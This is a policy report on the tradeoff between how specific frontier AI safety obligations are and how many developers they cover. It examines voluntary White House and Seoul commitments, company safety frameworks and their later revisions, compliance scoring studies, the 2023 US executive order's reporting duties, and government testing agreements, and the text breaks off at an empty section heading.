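# The tradeoff between specificity and reach in frontier AI safety obligations

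## What specificity and reach mean, and why they might trade off

Policymakers use the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. A small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build these systems at very high cost. Many researchers fear that people could use them for cyber, chemical or biological attacks, or that a system could copy itself and do harm on its own. Governments have responded with safety obligations that require companies to test models for dangerous abilities, guard them against theft, report accidents and let outsiders check the work.

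Frontier AI safety obligations vary in specificity, meaning how precisely they state what a company must do. One law might require that models be safe, while another might require a developer to report a defined kind of incident to a named office within 72 hours. Lawyers could argue for years over whether a company has met the first duty, but a clerk could check whether a report arrived on time. Obligations also vary in reach, meaning which companies they bind, from a handful of developers to every firm that offers an AI service to the public. The two may trade off, because a government may be able to write exact duties only when they apply to a few companies. If so, extending a law to more companies would mean making its rules vaguer.

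In this report, specificity means how exactly a rule sets out what a developer must do, by when, to what standard and with what proof. Reach means how many developers and models the rule covers and, just as importantly, how much of the risk they account for. A rule covering five companies has wide reach if they account for nearly all the risk, but very little if a sixth company outside the rule sells an equally dangerous model.

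A law can be exact about one thing and loose about another, so *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) rates individual requirements rather than whole regimes. It also looks at three layers: the statute, the regulations an agency issues under it, and the voluntary standards that standards bodies write. The lower layers add detail to the higher ones, so a statute that seems vague may be supplemented by very exact regulations or standards, and a fair comparison has to count both.

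### How a rule picks its subjects

A government can decide who a rule covers in four ways. It can list companies by name, in a commitment, order or statute that applies only to them. It can set a threshold, a measurable line such as an amount of training compute, revenue or spending, above which duties apply automatically. It can give an authority the power of designation, which lets officials decide case by case whether a company or model falls under stricter duties. Or it can write a class-wide rule for everyone who does a kind of activity, whatever their size. Laws often mix these methods, and some have tiers, with light duties for many firms and heavy ones for a few.

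Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a given type of model, more compute tends to bring more capability, which is why the EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10^25 FLOP and a 2023 US executive order set one at 10^26.

Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran a series of workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, saw another advantage in compute thresholds. The most compute-intensive models of that time cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high threshold was narrow by design and exempted small developers without a separate rule.

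*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested from a group of scholars in September 2024, gives the fullest treatment of thresholds. It describes the design problem as deciding which entities must comply with which obligations, and defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The quantity can measure the developer (number of employees), the resources used to build the model (compute or dollars), the model itself (its score on a test of hacking skill) or its impact (number of users). US workplace law uses a threshold of the first kind when it partly exempts businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping injury logs.

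Bommasani and colleagues recommend basing a threshold on the quantity that fits the rule's purpose. They also concede that every threshold is crude, because it imposes a sharp cutoff on risk that rises gradually. Compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and the usefulness of any compute threshold changes as training methods improve.

Each method has a weakness. A list of names leaves no doubt about who must comply, but it goes out of date when a new company catches up. Designation lets officials follow the risk as it moves, but they have to build a case each time. A threshold lets a company work out for itself whether a rule applies, and Schuett and colleagues stress that a developer must be able to do this before it has to comply. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly during training, so it makes little sense to base a pre-training duty on them rather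 than on compute, which a developer can plan in advance.

### Precise rules and general standards

Legal scholars studied the precision of rules long before they studied AI. In 1983, the law professor Colin Diver divided precision into three qualities in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*. A rule is transparent if its words have a settled meaning for the people it addresses. It is accessible if those people can easily apply it to real situations. It is congruent if following it produces the result the rulemaker wanted.

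His running example was the American rule, then in force, that required airline pilots to retire at 60. The rule is easy to understand, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some unsafe ones flying. A regulator could instead bar any pilot who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident. That wording follows the rule's purpose closely, but two examiners might interpret it differently. Or the regulator could publish tables that combine age, flying hours, blood pressure, eyesight and a dozen other measures, which might sort pilots accurately but would take a great deal of work. Adding exceptions to the age rule, or a list of factors to the unreasonable-risk rule, only brings back one of the same defects. The 72-hour incident deadline and a compute threshold are both the same kind of rule as the age limit. The deadline is transparent and accessible, but only as congruent as its definition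 of an incident.

Diver proposed that rulemakers add up four kinds of costs and benefits: how many people comply, how often the rule covers cases it shouldn't or misses cases it should cover, what the rule costs to write, and what it costs to apply. He concluded that the best degree of precision differs from rule to rule and that generalizations about it are suspect. His warning applies to any general claim linking a rule's precision to the number of firms it covers.

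*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes a rule, whose content is set before anyone acts, from a standard, whose content is set afterwards, when an official or a judge decides what the words required. Rules cost more to create because someone must do the research in advance, while standards cost more to use because each company must guess at their meaning and each official must work it out again. The case for a precise rule therefore grows with the number of times it will apply. If *R* is the extra cost of drafting the rule and *s* is the extra cost of each application of the standard, the rule is cheaper once the number of applications exceeds *R*/*s*.

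Some invented figures show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the precise rule costs 5 million dollars more to draft than the vague standard, but each application of the standard costs 50,000 dollars more than applying the rule. The rule pays for itself after 100 applications. If each firm makes four filings a year, a thousand firms reach that number in about nine days, while seven firms take about three and a half years, by which time AI may have changed enough to make the rule useless.

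Kaplow's reasoning complicates the supposed tradeoff because it makes wide reach a reason for precision, while a regulator with seven companies to watch might as well judge each on its own facts. Practice gives the argument some support. Diver compared the penalty policies of four US agencies and found that the Mine Safety and Health Administration had both the largest caseload and the most transparent penalty standard. He also found that large, scattered enforcement staffs push rules toward extreme clarity in tax law and workplace safety. Four agencies are a small sample, but the mechanism is plausible and isn't specific to mining.

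However, a rule saves money on later cases only if they resemble the first. Speeding recurs in much the same form every day, but it is less clear that testing a new AI model does. Kaplow also separates when a law gets its content from how complicated that content is. This distinction is useful for AI because a precise duty can be as simple as a deadline or as elaborate as a full testing protocol.

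Schuett and colleagues apply this choice to frontier AI, with a spectrum that runs from the principle that systems should be safe and secure to a rule that developers must evaluate models for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. To decide how specific a requirement can safely be, they ask how well people understand the risk, whether it is clear which behavior would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely the companies' interests match the public's. They use these questions to assess nine safety practices from a 2023 UK government paper and conclude that most of the requirements should stay fairly abstract for now. Reporting is an exception, because governments can already list the kinds of information that developers should hand over.

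They recommend beginning with principles, supervising closely, and moving toward rules as good practice settles and regulators learn. Part of their reasoning runs against the tradeoff, because it implies that vague duties are bearable when they cover few firms. Only a handful of companies build frontier systems, and companies worth billions can live with some uncertainty about what a principle requires of them. A regulator can also judge a safety plan more easily than it can write one.

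That advice assumes that, in 2024, safety practices were immature and regulators lacked enough expertise. Schuett and colleagues accept that relying more on rules might be better if these assumptions don't hold. Regulation also doesn't always become more detailed over time. US nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and moved toward principles from the 1990s, after it became clear that the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island. However, those regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the military had developed the technology, an advantage no AI regulator has had.

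### Reasons to expect a tradeoff

One reason specificity and reach might trade off is that a specific duty can cost every firm the same amount, whatever its size. Suppose a duty to run a prescribed set of evaluations costs each firm 2 million dollars a year, a figure made up for illustration. The total would be 14 million dollars for seven firms and 2 billion for a thousand. A firm that earns 5 billion dollars a year would spend 0.04% of its revenue on the duty. A firm that earns 10 million would spend 20%, and might well give up building models. A legislature that wanted to cover both firms would have to weaken the duty or exempt the small firm, and exempting small firms narrows the reach again.

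In this example, though, the cost of the duty ruins the small firm, and a duty can be specific without being expensive. Bommasani and colleagues note that incident reporting costs a company something only when an incident occurs, and that a government can ask for more documents when the incident is more severe. A specific reporting deadline might therefore suit many firms that could never afford a prescribed evaluation. Fixed costs are an objection to *demanding* duties for small firms, not to specific duties in general.

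A separate difficulty is that AI developers differ in staff, budget, model design and how they release their models. A duty to monitor how customers use a model makes sense for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but makes very little sense for one that publishes the model for anyone to download. Diver gives the example of water pollution, where the harm from a given discharge depends on the stream and the cost of preventing it depends on the industry. When a rule that fits some cases badly would have serious consequences, he expects rulemakers to choose either very flexible formulas or very intricate ones. Drafters don't face that choice when a rule covers only a few similar companies, since one exact text may fit them all.

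The regulator also needs enough staff to review what firms submit. Suppose, again for illustration, that each report takes three staff-weeks to review and each firm files four a year. Reviewing reports from ten firms would take 120 staff-weeks a year, which two or three people can supply. For a thousand firms it would take 12,000, or some 250 people with the right expertise. In 2023 Toner and Fist gave the shortage of AI capacity in US agencies as one reason to hold off on detailed duties and begin with information-gathering. Handling reports can be expensive even in better-established fields. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that mandatory incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, although they think the benefits likely far exceed that.

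An official might, however, need three weeks per report only to form a judgment. If the rule were exact enough to check each report in a day, a thousand firms would require 800 staff-weeks rather than 12,000. Schuett and colleagues likewise expect principles to cost more to enforce than rules. A staff shortage therefore limits how many firms a regulator can examine in depth, but it also gives a regulator that oversees many firms a reason to prefer exact duties to vague ones.

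Political resistance is harder to quantify. The more people who must agree on a rule, and the further apart their values, the harder it is to reach agreement, and Diver expects such bodies to settle on open-ended wording that postpones the disagreement. He was writing about legislatures and multi-member agencies, but it seems fair to extend his point to the companies that lobby them, since a rule for a thousand firms gives far more of them a reason to object, and exact wording lets each one see what it stands to lose. If a bill covers seven companies, everyone else is free to support or ignore it.

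### Reasons to doubt it

Narrow reach does not stop a law's details from becoming outdated. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), describes a 1992 US statute on home copying of music that was highly specific and covered a small, well-known group of products. Congress expected digital audio tape to become common in homes and wrote detailed rules for digital recorders, including royalties built into the price of the equipment. The statute's definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early mp3 player that copied files from hard drives, the court found that the statute did not apply to the device.

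LawAI holds that exact rules can still be worth having. A speed limit of 55 is easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, and it is often worth having even though some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. But frontier AI is not yet a familiar activity like driving.

When rules cover only a few companies, those companies can also end up shaping them. The firms have much of the expertise and the information about what their models can do, so a regulator that wants to write detailed rules has to rely on them for much of the detail. Toner and Fist warn that powerful incumbents could capture the regulation, and Schuett and colleagues raise a similar concern about standards bodies dominated by industry. The likely result is detailed rules that require little beyond what the companies already do. Such rules would be specific but add little protection, so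 the content of a detailed duty deserves as much attention as its length.

Finally, a narrow rule may miss the risk. Toner and Fist expected that new methods might need less compute, and that strict duties above a compute line would tempt developers into creative accounting to stay below it. They compare this to the US requirement that banks report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. Each added duty makes it more profitable to stay below the line. If a rule is narrowed so that its duties can be more detailed, those duties can then shrink its reach further, and the share of the risk it covers may fall even if the number of firms it covers stays the same.

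The cases test the claim that detailed duties are possible only when they cover few developers. Vague duties on a few firms would count against the claim, because they would show that covering few firms does not by itself produce detail, and perhaps that it reduces the need for detail. Detailed duties on many firms would count against it more heavily, because governments would have achieved detail without limiting coverage to a few firms. The claim could still hold in a weaker form if the duties that spread to many firms cost little to meet, such as forms and deadlines, while prescribed evaluations and outside audits applied only to a few.

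## Voluntary commitments by named companies since 2023

The voluntary safety commitments that AI companies have made to governments since 2023 cover only the companies named as signatories, which is about the narrowest reach a safety obligation can have, and they have no legal force even over those companies. Covering few developers may not be enough to produce detailed duties, because each company had to agree to every word and so had a chance to keep out detail it didn't want.

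### Eight promises at the White House

On July 21, 2023, President Biden hosted seven companies at the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven made the same eight promises, which appear in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), a copy of the White House fact sheet.

The promise to test was among the firmest. The companies agreed to "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", with independent experts doing part of the work. They accepted a deadline but named no test and no result that would stop a release. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) discusses a longer version, which only loosely defines what the tests should cover. It lists misuse, harm to society and threats to national security, with biology and cyber as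 examples, followed by "other safety areas".

Other promises gave companies even less guidance. Each company would invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the fact sheet doesn't specify an amount or describe the attackers. Each would also help "address society's greatest challenges", a promise so broad that it would be hard to break. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted the same day that some promises called for outside oversight without naming who would do the auditing.

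Eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the White House changed the scope between the first two rounds. In July 2023 the promises covered only models more powerful than the best then on the market, such as GPT-4, so a company well behind the leaders would have had no obligations. From September, they covered models more powerful than the company's own best model.

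The number of companies had more than doubled, and the eight commitments suited some of the new ones poorly. Several mostly do not develop models, so a promise to protect model weights meant little for them. Wang and colleagues recommend writing future commitments for particular companies or for one layer of the supply chain. Their advice supports the idea that it is hard to write specific commitments for dissimilar companies, although these commitments were already vague when they covered only seven.

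### What Seoul asked for and what it left open

At the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

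The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a longer text with a more international group of signatories. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Mistral of France, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu of China. The UK government had added more companies to the list by February 2025.

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full wording. Each company would set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced, explain how it would stay within them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold, which was more demanding than anything in the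 White House fact sheet.

However, each company chose which risks counted as severe, where to set the thresholds and how to measure a model against them. A company that set its thresholds very high could therefore keep every promise without changing what it did. The phrase "as appropriate" occurs four times, qualifying risk assessment before and during training, the use of evaluation results, government input on thresholds, and the sharing of confidential details with governments. Companies also had to explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in assessing their risks. The signatories accepted that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but did not agree on who would assess this.

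Only the duty to publish had a deadline, so anyone could check whether companies had met it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that twelve companies had published a framework and six had not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. The exact wording made these failures easy to see, but it gave nobody the power to enforce the duty. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two important Chinese developers, had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework.

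### Detail in the companies' own frameworks

The companies made more specific commitments in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, OpenAI followed, and Google DeepMind published the third in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit. All three are based on promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain dangerous capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists these capability thresholds first among the features shared by the twelve frameworks it surveyed in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

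Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version dated July 8, sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. For models that meet this threshold, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as the ones it first built for this purpose, access controls for trusted users exempt from the filters, continual attempts to break the safeguards, and security controls. It says the specifics may change but the protection will not get weaker.

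The higher threshold concerns new kinds of weapon. A model meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic's footnotes specify that there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, that the team has millions of dollars, that the comparison is with a world that has only the best models of 2023, and that the weapon could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. For models that meet this threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold, over a wider set of uses. It recommends that the industry as a whole meet a tougher standard by making a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more likely to cause such a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard on its own.

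The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, ties the response more closely to release. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards, expanding testing and adding security controls, so the threshold had some practical effect.

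OpenAI is supposed to withhold a model that crosses its High threshold until the safeguards are ready, which is a firmer commitment than Anthropic's promise to maintain a set of protections. Anthropic specifies the attacker, the weapon and the safeguards more exactly. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's wording for leaving it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Neither company names a test that would settle whether a model has crossed its threshold. Executives decide at both companies. OpenAI's leadership may accept the remaining risk, and Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision.

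### Promises the companies loosened

A company that writes its own rules can also rewrite them, and several did so in 2025 and 2026.

| Company and date of change | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thresholds for dangerous powers of persuasion | Persuasion outside the framework |
| xAI, August 2025 | Outside testing of safeguards; "immediate" notice to law enforcement | No commitment to outside testing; xAI "may notify" law enforcement |
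| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for faster AI research with an example: twice the 2020–2024 rate | Acceleration from "historical rates", with no figure |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | A pause if safeguards are not ready for the next capability level | Delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Unredacted risk reports for all regular-clearance staff | Unredacted risk reports for at least 200 employees |

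Stelling and colleagues documented the xAI and Google DeepMind changes by comparing successive versions of the texts. They found no published justification for either change. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. The xAI case looks worse. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and in July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose cyber abilities exceeded them. The final version of the framework, published the next month, omitted the thresholds.

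OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument "entirely unpersuasive".

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) extended its framework to cover models that might interfere with attempts to direct or shut them down. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the April 2026 update, the company added a set of capability levels to track and a stricter security standard, but its new section on governance was thin.

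Anthropic is the clearest case of a company that made exact promises, missed some of them, and then loosened them. Its first policy required evaluations every three months and a sixfold safety buffer between current models and the next threshold. In October 2024, after reviewing its own compliance, Anthropic reported that one round of evaluations had finished three days late, that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one area its tests were not designed to establish the buffer. Outsiders could judge these failures because the promises were numerical. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the buffer with a more general requirement. It said that rushing made evaluations worse and that nobody could yet predict the right buffer with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but the new promises were also easier to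 keep.

The change of February 2026 went much further. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It now promises to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until it can match them. Both promises apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, so the weapons thresholds no longer trigger a promised delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

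thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people outside the company regard this as a broken commitment. It is harder to call it a breach of the Seoul commitments, because the signatories agreed that their approaches to all the listed commitments, including the one not to proceed, "may evolve" as long as they explained why in public. Anthropic published its reasons at length.

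Anthropic thought it could not keep its promise, mainly because other developers had not made the same one. If one company paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Other companies' frameworks also take competitors into account. Google DeepMind may weigh the extra risk from a model against what competitors already offer, and Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. These clauses run against the supposed tradeoff between specificity and reach, because the strictest promises covered only the companies that made them, and Anthropic saw that limited reach as the main obstacle to keeping its own.

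In the same rewrite, Anthropic made its reporting commitments more specific. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and, roughly once a year, commissions an outside check of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Outside experts must review the substance of a risk report only if the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review, or if the report covers a model able to automate AI research and its public version omits important information. Schuett and colleagues had expected reporting to be easier to specify than safeguards.

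### How well the companies kept their promises

Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45%. The first group probably already worked in ways that suited the promises.

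Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 at zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies average 17%.) Only Anthropic showed that it had a program to detect insider threats. The second-lowest average was 34%, for encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and eight companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, and no company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, but half of them passed automatically because they made no audio or image models.

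A company can score zero on a commitment it kept if it published no evidence of doing so. The signatories had not agreed to publish evidence for most of the eight commitments, and companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret. The low score for model weights is therefore stronger evidence of how little outsiders can verify than of how well the companies guard their models.

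Vague wording made scoring harder. Two researchers separately rated each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they disagreed on 117. The researchers blame much of this on ambiguous wording and uneven documentation. When a promise was very broad, they gave credit for any constructive step, so vague wording may have raised scores. For example, Meta got the point for "protecting children" because it worked with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies still did badly on the promises about insider threats and bug reports, which were among the more concrete ones.

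Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, for the policy it had before its 2026 rewrite, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, came third. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers call their benchmark aspirational, since those industries had decades to develop their methods. They also marked companies down for writing "may" instead of "will", so the low scores partly reflect vague wording.

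The frameworks were weakest at setting fixed standards that outsiders could judge companies against. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying what would count as either. The median score was 6% for measures against loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes.

Both studies rely on published text, so either could make a company look better or worse than it is. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that more disclosure cannot solve this problem, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They propose giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information. Under a voluntary commitment, a company has to grant this access only if it promised to.

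### Why the promises stayed vague

One explanation is that companies agree only to what they can do with little sacrifice. All 16 White House signatories reported their models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, and all joined a forum for sharing information. Few gave the government anything confidential. None of the twelve frameworks contains a promise to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Companies could make this promise without any scientific advance, but they would risk embarrassment.

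Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk committees and internal auditors, which AI companies could copy. Yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only G42 had a dedicated management risk committee. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best governance provisions found anywhere in the group would score 75%. The median company scored 20%, which suggests that companies knew of stronger provisions and left them out.

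The other explanation is that nobody yet knew what to specify. For risk analysis, a company that copied the best available provision on every criterion would still score only 39%. Anthropic (2026) describes the difficulty in biology. Its models now pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. An exact biological threshold written in 2023 would probably have relied on a test that later models made useless.

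Anthropic has an interest in this explanation because it excuses the company's own retreat. But Schuett and colleagues, who were not defending a company's record, also judged in 2024 that safety practices were too immature for detailed rules. Ignorance seems most likely to explain the vague thresholds and risk estimates, and reluctance most of the gaps in audit, oversight and outside access. Neither explains well why Anthropic originally promised to pause, because that promise was clear, potentially very expensive and not legally required.

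### Voluntary promises as drafts of later law

Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that the commitments supplied the content of later laws. GovAI describes company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, and Anthropic counts this among its policy's successes. The order of events supports this view, since the leading companies wrote the first frameworks, the Seoul signatories adopted the idea, and legislators then made published frameworks binding. Several large developers had already written frameworks by then, which made it harder for others to call requiring them impractical.

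The laws mainly took over the duty to have a framework and publish it, the part of the Seoul text that was already exact. The companies still write most of the frameworks' content. Some now keep one document for their legal duties and another for their voluntary goals. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework covering its legal duties in California and under the EU's code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond current legal requirements, which it can still loosen at any time.

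## Reporting to the US government under the 2023 and 2026 executive orders

Only two of the sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments showed that they shared non-public information with the government. On October 30, 2023, three months after the first companies signed, President Biden made some of this sharing mandatory for developers of very large models. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), covered subjects including immigration and consumer protection, and set out the reporting duties in section 4.2.

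### What developers had to report

The 2023 order targeted "dual-use foundation models", meaning roughly general-purpose models that could seriously threaten national security or public health. Because that description was vague, the order also set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, which the Commerce Department could change. No publicly known model had passed the threshold at the time, so the duty at first applied to companies planning models larger than any on the market. They had to report their plans as well as their finished models.

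A covered company had to describe its current and planned training runs and how it protected them from sophisticated attackers. It also had to state who owned and held the model weights and how it protected those weights. It had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to misuse a model or make it fail, and what it had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for these tests. Until then, the order itself listed the subjects to report on, including whether a model made it easier to develop biological weapons, could find and exploit software flaws, or could copy itself.

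These duties were more specific than the voluntary commitments on the same subjects. Companies could also report on their security to the government confidentially instead of publishing the details.

However, the order only required companies to report information. It set no minimum level of security and specified no test result that would delay a release. Companies had to report test results, but the order didn't require any particular test, so a company that tested very little would have had little to report.

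Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, had a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower than the general threshold. These models are usually much smaller than chatbots but might be more useful for designing a pathogen, and the general threshold would not have covered them. A lower threshold includes smaller developers, which is easier to justify when they only have to file a report.

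Companies also had to report the location and computing power of any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, 10^26 operations would take about twelve days, although real training runs are slower. The government could therefore look for companies that had the means to train a covered model but had not reported one.

### Powers from older laws

A president cannot create duties for private companies without some authority from Congress, and Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, notes that Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War-era law that gives presidents powers for national defense. The Commerce Department had long used the law to survey companies that supply the military. Biden relied on a different power to require reports from cloud providers about foreign customers who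 trained large models. He based those duties on an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, according to his message to Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*.

The Act suited a reporting duty, since a government that can survey the makers of aircraft parts can plausibly survey the makers of models with military uses. Using the same survey power to set safety standards would have been harder. The legal basis may therefore explain the duty's limits just as well as the small number of companies does. Even so, tech groups threatened to challenge the order, according to NOTUS, a Washington news outlet.

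### The rule Commerce proposed

The order left the timetable to Commerce, which proposed a rule in September 2024. Each quarter, a company would tell the department whether it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations, or planned to within six months. Large computing clusters would trigger the same notice. Commerce would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer, with seven days for any follow-up. The questions would cover training, weights and red-team results, plus a broad catch-all for other information about safety, reliability and national security.

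Commerce expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, which would have filed at most 60 notices a year. If each notice took three staff-weeks to review, as assumed earlier for illustration, about four people could have handled them all. With so few respondents, Commerce could also send each company its own questions. Kaplow's reasoning suggests that a regulator with few cases has little need to fix a rule's content in advance. Commerce left many of the questions until it knew what a company was doing, but it did fix the deadlines in advance.

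The proposed rule is fairly good evidence that covering only a few companies makes detailed reporting practical, but weaker evidence that reporting has to be limited this way. A quarterly notice takes little work, so Commerce could have required one from a hundred companies and sent the tailored questions to only a few.

### What ended in January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department had not finalized its rule, so the quarterly reports never began. The department had already used the Defense Production Act to demand some information from developers, and the revocation also ended the policy behind those demands. The government no longer required companies to disclose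 information about training runs before the runs finished, and companies did not have to provide any substitute.

The Act remained in force, so a later president could try again, and state legislators adopted the 10^26 threshold for their own laws. The order's history also shows that executive action is not always fast. Biden could sign the order without waiting for Congress, but Commerce took more than ten months to propose the details, and four months later a new president could cancel the effort in a day.

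### Testing agreements with CAISI

Voluntary testing continued after the change of president. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The office that runs this work is now best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form, for a total of five companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

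By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or missing safeguards so that evaluators could measure what the models could do without them. This access is much deeper than a written report provides, and CAISI arranged it even though no law required it. CAISI had a staff of about 30 and a budget of less than $15 million a year, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. An office of that size could hardly test the models of a hundred developers.

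The testing may be very detailed, but the public obligation to take part is not. NIST said the agreements were flexible so they could keep up with AI, and it did not announce a minimum number of tests or a test result that would hold back a model. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier company.

CAISI's position is also insecure because Congress has not written its responsibilities into law, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains. Administration officials told it to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November 2026 it had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and officials had asked its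 staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In September, Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, according to Compton's *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), and CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### The order of June 2026

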